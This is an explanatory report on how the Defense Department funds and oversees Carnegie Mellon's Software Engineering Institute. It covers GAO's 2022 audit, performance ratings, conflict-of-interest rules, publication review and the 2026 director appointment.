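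Civilian agencies tend to have narrower questions. A Software Engineering Institute list of work for the Federal Aviation Administration's research organizations includes a project that used machine learning to find the worst-case execution time of avionics software, which is the longest a program could take to finish a task. A late response in an aircraft can be as dangerous as a wrong one. The project was to produce reports and a prototype model.

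The same list includes a 2014–2016 project on when software becomes too complex to certify and a 2015–2017 project on the safety risks of virtual machines in aircraft. The agency was already paying attention to software certification, and machine learning was a new tool for that work. The agenda seems to have come more from the customer's regulatory duties than from any plan at the SEI to expand its AI research.

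The institute's earlier work can also affect which projects come to it. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* describes a joint center concerned with whether military personnel can depend on AI and autonomous systems. Paul Nielsen, the SEI's director, said the institute was well placed to support the center because it had helped define AI engineering, the discipline of building AI systems that are secure, reliable and usable at scale. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but DoD would plausibly bring a new AI problem to a group that had already worked on similar ones.

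The SEI has also tried to influence what the government as a whole funds. In 2021 it published a national research agenda, *Architecting the Future of Software Engineering*. Two years later, federal funding agencies, laboratories and companies used it as the starting point for a workshop, according to a report from NITRD (2024), the federal program that coordinates computing research. The participants picked three areas from the agenda: software development with AI assistance, assurance of systems that change continuously, and the engineering of AI-enabled systems.

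Two of these areas closely resemble the priorities in DoD's fiscal 2026 budget for the institute, which included AI-generated software and the verification of AI-enabled systems. The SEI may therefore have helped shape the demand for its own research. The overlap alone doesn't prove this, because the rapid progress of generative AI gave DoD and the institute the same reasons to study these problems.

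## How performance and independence are checked

The office that pays for a project, called the work sponsor, is usually the first to judge it. Under the Department of Defense instruction, work sponsors are to report any concerns about the results and how much the work helped their mission. The primary sponsor then assesses the whole institute every year on the technical quality, responsiveness, value and timeliness of its work.

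### The yearly assessment

The SEI's primary sponsor uses an automated tool to collect ratings from a portion of the institute's customers each quarter, according to GAO's *Federal Research Centers* (2022). Some other centers' surveys leave out small projects. Lincoln Laboratory's covers only projects with more than $150,000 in funding during the year, and one study center's covers only projects with at least one staff year of work. GAO mentions no such cutoff for the SEI, where the average project is only about one staff year.

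Across the ten centers, customers rate things such as general impact, adherence to schedule, innovation, documentation and the working relationship. One primary sponsor, which GAO did not name, discusses possible corrective action with its center whenever a project scores three out of five or lower. Under the instruction, every sponsoring agreement must require the center to submit a plan for fixing unsatisfactory performance.

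The primary sponsor chairs a yearly program review with the SEI and its major customers to discuss the past year's performance and the program plan. Within two weeks, the sponsor issues guidance for the coming year. Separate financial reviews cover costs, which matters under a cost-reimbursement contract because a customer who is happy with the engineering may not notice high overhead.

GAO described how sponsors collect ratings but did not publish any scores, so its review doesn't show how well the SEI performed.

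### What satisfied customers do not prove

Primary sponsors for six of the ten centers told GAO that they struggle to measure effectiveness because the effects of research may take years to appear or may be hard to quantify. GAO did not say whether the SEI was one of these six centers.

In software security, the value of work often takes years to judge and is hard to measure. The Pentagon test office can tell fairly soon whether the SEI delivered its threat-imitation tools on time and whether they run. It may take years to learn whether the tools exposed weaknesses that an enemy would have used. If they did, the main benefit is an attack that fails or never happens, which is hard to count.

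Sponsors use customer ratings, or the rate at which technology moves into use, as substitutes for measuring effectiveness directly. A high rating is decent evidence that the work helped the office that ordered it. But it doesn't show that another organization would have done worse or charged more, because the customer normally sees only one version of the work. It also doesn't show that the findings were correct. A program manager may rate a report highly because it supports a decision already made, and rate an accurate report lower because it delays the program.

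Two other sponsors tried to learn more. The sponsor of the Navy's study center hired an outside firm to evaluate customer surveys, interview selected customers and ask other senior officials for their views. The sponsor of the RAND Arroyo Center, which works for the Army, was developing a way to check, after a project ended, whether its findings had informed a leader's decision. GAO did not report a similar follow-up at the SEI, though one would suit it because a prototype has little effect unless someone adopts it.

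### The 2022 audit and the overdue revision

GAO conducted its review from June 2021 to July 2022. It read the centers' agreements, comprehensive reviews, yearly assessments and customer feedback, and interviewed officials. It then compared DoD's oversight with federal internal control standards, under which managers should obtain and use good information.

GAO found that every primary sponsor measured performance at least once a year, but that Instruction 5000.77 did not expressly require sponsors to send the results to the Research and Engineering office. Sponsors had to report staff years and obligations annually. They had to report performance information to the office only through the comprehensive review, which might be five years away. The office also chairs an annual meeting with sponsors and center directors, but the meeting's purpose under the instruction is to review DoD's strategy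 and priorities.

The office had already had trouble getting detailed spending data from sponsors. Its officials had redesigned a reporting form to show spending on individual projects, which could help them find duplicate work. Some sponsors used the new form, but others sent less detailed information in the old format. GAO did not report that any sponsor had withheld performance data, but it reasoned that a reluctant sponsor could.

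The gap is somewhat narrower than it appears in GAO's account, because primary sponsors must also answer the office's ad hoc requests for information under the Department of Defense instruction. The office can therefore ask for ratings at any time, though it may not get everything it asks for, as the dispute over the form shows.

GAO recommended that the next update of the instruction require sponsors to provide information on performance and effectiveness every year. DoD agreed, and said in its reply that it expected to begin the revision in fiscal 2023 and issue it in fiscal 2025. Such revisions typically take 18 months, but DoD expected this one to take several months longer because of a new requirement to notify Congress before changing the instruction. In the meantime, it promised to apply GAO's recommended reporting requirement through the directors' meeting for fiscal 2022.

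DoD missed its deadline for revising the 2018 instruction. In June 2025 it told GAO that the revision was in review and that it still planned to issue it by the end of the fiscal year on September 30. But the Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, a list with entries as recent as August 28, 2026, still shows the 2018 version, last changed in December 2019. GAO lists its recommendation as open, though the latest information in its status note is from June 2025.

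It is also unclear whether the interim arrangement took effect. GAO wrote in its status note that DoD "plans to release" interim guidance on the directors' meeting, which suggests DoD had not yet issued it at the time. Sponsors may share their ratings anyway, but the written policy still doesn't require them to do so every year.

### A sponsor inside the oversight office

The missing requirement probably matters less for the SEI than for most centers. GAO found that the office of the Deputy Chief Technology Officer for Science and Technology, part of the Research and Engineering office, developed policy for all ten centers and housed the representative of the SEI's primary sponsor. The policy staff could therefore get the SEI's ratings from colleagues. The office also handled Lincoln Laboratory and MITRE's center, so it was well placed to notice when two of the three were doing similar work.

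The same chain of command prepares and approves the SEI's reviews, so fewer outsiders check the sponsor's judgment. The instruction names the under secretary for research and engineering as primary sponsor and also lets that official approve the sponsor's reviews. GAO placed the sponsor's role with the deputy. Under that arrangement a second official approves the reviews, but that official is the under secretary, who is the deputy's boss.

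The Research and Engineering office also divides the limited supply of staff years between its own three centers and other sponsors' centers, which gives it a reason to favor its own. According to GAO, the office's centers had 3,379 of the 6,053 staff years in fiscal 2021, or 56 percent, and received 61 percent of the money. The figures don't suggest favoritism, since the three centers had the same number of staff years in fiscal 2019, while the total for all ten centers rose slightly.

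Some checks come from outside the office. The Air Force awards the contract, Congress receives annual reports on staff years and spending, and GAO conducts occasional audits. These checks mostly cover money and procedure, so they are unlikely to reveal whether the SEI gave a customer poor technical advice.

### Independence from vendors

A hypothetical case shows how far the SEI's independence goes. Suppose an Army program office wants to field an AI system that finds vehicles in drone video. It asks the SEI to evaluate the system, and SEI engineers discover that it often misses vehicles in snow.

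The institute has a legal duty to avoid conflicts of interest and can't sell a competing product. The Department of Defense instruction also requires people who can influence findings to file a yearly statement listing any financial interest above $15,000 in a single company, apart from diversified mutual funds. Carnegie Mellon may instead review each task for conflicts. It must also audit compliance and give the primary sponsor a yearly list of conflicts and how it dealt with them.

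These checks should identify an engineer who owns $50,000 of the vendor's stock, but they are less likely to identify one who hopes to work for the vendor or who helped invent the method under test, because a statement of financial interests won't reveal either. The instruction's definition of a personal conflict is broad enough to include both, since it covers anyone who can influence findings and who may lack objectivity or appear to.

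The university's other work is harder to check. Another department at Carnegie Mellon could have a research agreement with the vendor that the university would not have to disclose to DoD. The primary sponsor must periodically assess whether the university's work impairs the SEI, but it may not know about all of it.

According to the Department of War memorandum on contracting rules, DoD may not fund an FFRDC if one of its directors or trustees also sits on the board of a company with a DoD contract, unless DoD has approved a conflict-of-interest policy for the FFRDC's board members. The SEI is part of a university, so the rule presumably applies to Carnegie Mellon's trustees. With an approved policy, a trustee could also serve on the vendor's board.

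The SEI also wants more money from industry. In its 2026 advertisement for a new director, Carnegie Mellon University sought partnerships in which "companies invest real dollars" while the institute keeps its neutrality. Even a careful SEI evaluation of a vendor would be less convincing if that vendor were one of these partners.

### Independence from the sponsor

DoD controls much of the SEI's agenda, so the institute's independence from the department lies mostly in reaching its own technical conclusions on the questions it accepts.

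The choice of what to test can decide the result. The Army office is responsible for the project description, although SEI staff may help write it. If the description limits the tests to clear weather, the SEI could produce an accurate and favorable report that never mentions snow. The instruction requires centers to follow principles of scientific and engineering integrity, which gives the engineers grounds to object or at least to state the limits of the tests, but not the right to run tests that nobody has paid for. They could study the general problem as independent research if the SEI has money for it.

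If the tests do include snow and the report is critical, the Army can still field the system, since government officials make that decision. It can also give the SEI a low rating and take its next project elsewhere. That threat is fairly weak, because the institute has many small projects and could withstand losing one customer.

The Research and Engineering office has much more power over the SEI because it has a role in every project and renewal. It could also be the customer, since it belongs to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which GAO lists among the SEI's work sponsors. If it wanted to field the AI system itself, it would request the evaluation, approve it and later judge the evaluators. The comprehensive review must assess whether the SEI has stayed objective and independent, but the office, as primary sponsor, conducts that review too.

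GAO reported no case of a sponsor pressing the SEI to change a finding. This is weak evidence that sponsors never do this, because GAO was studying sole-source awards and performance information rather than interference.

The customer's interests also matter. A weapons-testing office has good reason to want faults found, but faults can delay a program office's schedule. Readers of an SEI evaluation of an AI system therefore need to know who ordered the evaluation and who chose the test conditions.

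### Freedom to publish

DoD's policy is to make the results of federally funded research available to the public, industry and scientists "as appropriate". The department's *Gold Standard Science Report* (2025) adds that public availability of DoD-funded data is part of its scientific and technical information program. But the FFRDC instruction requires each sponsoring agreement to describe how work will be reviewed before publication. The instruction sets no criteria, deadline or appeal process for this review, though the SEI's own agreement may.

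The SEI must send the results of all DoD-sponsored work to the Defense Technical Information Center, the department's central collection of research reports. The exceptions include Top Secret documents and some on cryptography and electronic intelligence. Other classified reports can go into the collection, so a report deposited there is not necessarily public.

Other DoD instructions govern who may read a report. The Research and Engineering office is responsible for one on distribution statements, the labels that show who may receive a technical document. According to the Department of War list, the department's administration and management office is responsible for two more, on clearing information for public release. One of these two has "security and policy review" in its title, so reviewers may consider more than whether a document contains secrets.

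Under these rules, the evaluation of the drone system would probably go to the Defense Technical Information Center. Another military office thinking of buying the same system could then learn about the problem with snow, if the label allowed it. The public probably would not learn about it, because an enemy could use a list of conditions in which the system fails, and the report might contain the vendor's proprietary data.

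Those are sound reasons to withhold a report, but an office that wanted to avoid embarrassment could also cite them, and an outsider usually can't tell which motive mattered. The lack of a critical SEI report is therefore poor evidence that a military AI system works. The institute can probably publish more freely on general methods for testing AI, since these need not reveal a particular system's weaknesses.

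### Carnegie Mellon and the new director

The SEI's director works for the university and reports to its vice president for research, Theresa Mayer. The heads of the institute's AI, cybersecurity and software divisions report to the director, who leads about 553 employees, according to the advertisement. This gives the staff some protection if a Pentagon official dislikes a finding, because they don't report to the Pentagon.

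Carnegie Mellon ran the 2026 search for a new SEI director. In February it announced that Paul Nielsen would step down after more than two decades and that it would form a search committee, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Paul Nielsen to Conclude Over Two Decades of Guiding the SEI's Growth*. It hired the search firm Spencer Stuart and asked for applications by April 20. On November 2 it named Jason M. Brown director and chief executive officer, according to the Software Engineering Institute's *Carnegie Mellon University Names Jason Brown Next Director and CEO* (2026).

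Instruction 5000.77 doesn't give DoD a vote or veto over a center's director. The SEI's contract or sponsoring agreement could contain such a right, and DoD may have had an informal say in Brown's appointment. DoD also had indirect influence, because the university required candidates to be able to obtain and keep a Department of War security clearance, and the job advertisement sought someone with credibility at the Pentagon. A university that depends on DoD's approval would also be unwise to choose a director the department distrusts.

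Before directing the institute, Nielsen spent 32 years in the Air Force, commanded its research laboratory and retired as a major general. Experience like his helps a director gain access and understand what military customers need, but it may also incline the director to see problems as they do.

The university has its own reasons to keep DoD satisfied. When DoD renewed the contract in 2025, Mayer said the institute's research put Carnegie Mellon University "squarely at the center" of the national effort to lead in trustworthy AI. In announcing Nielsen's departure, the university noted that the SEI's annual funding had more than tripled under him.

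The advertisement asked the next director to make the SEI the Defense Department's "go-to partner" and to protect its independence. These goals usually support each other, since DoD has little use for an adviser it can't trust, but they conflict when an important customer doesn't want to hear the advice. Brown would then have to defend that advice while reporting to a university that also wants to keep the customer.
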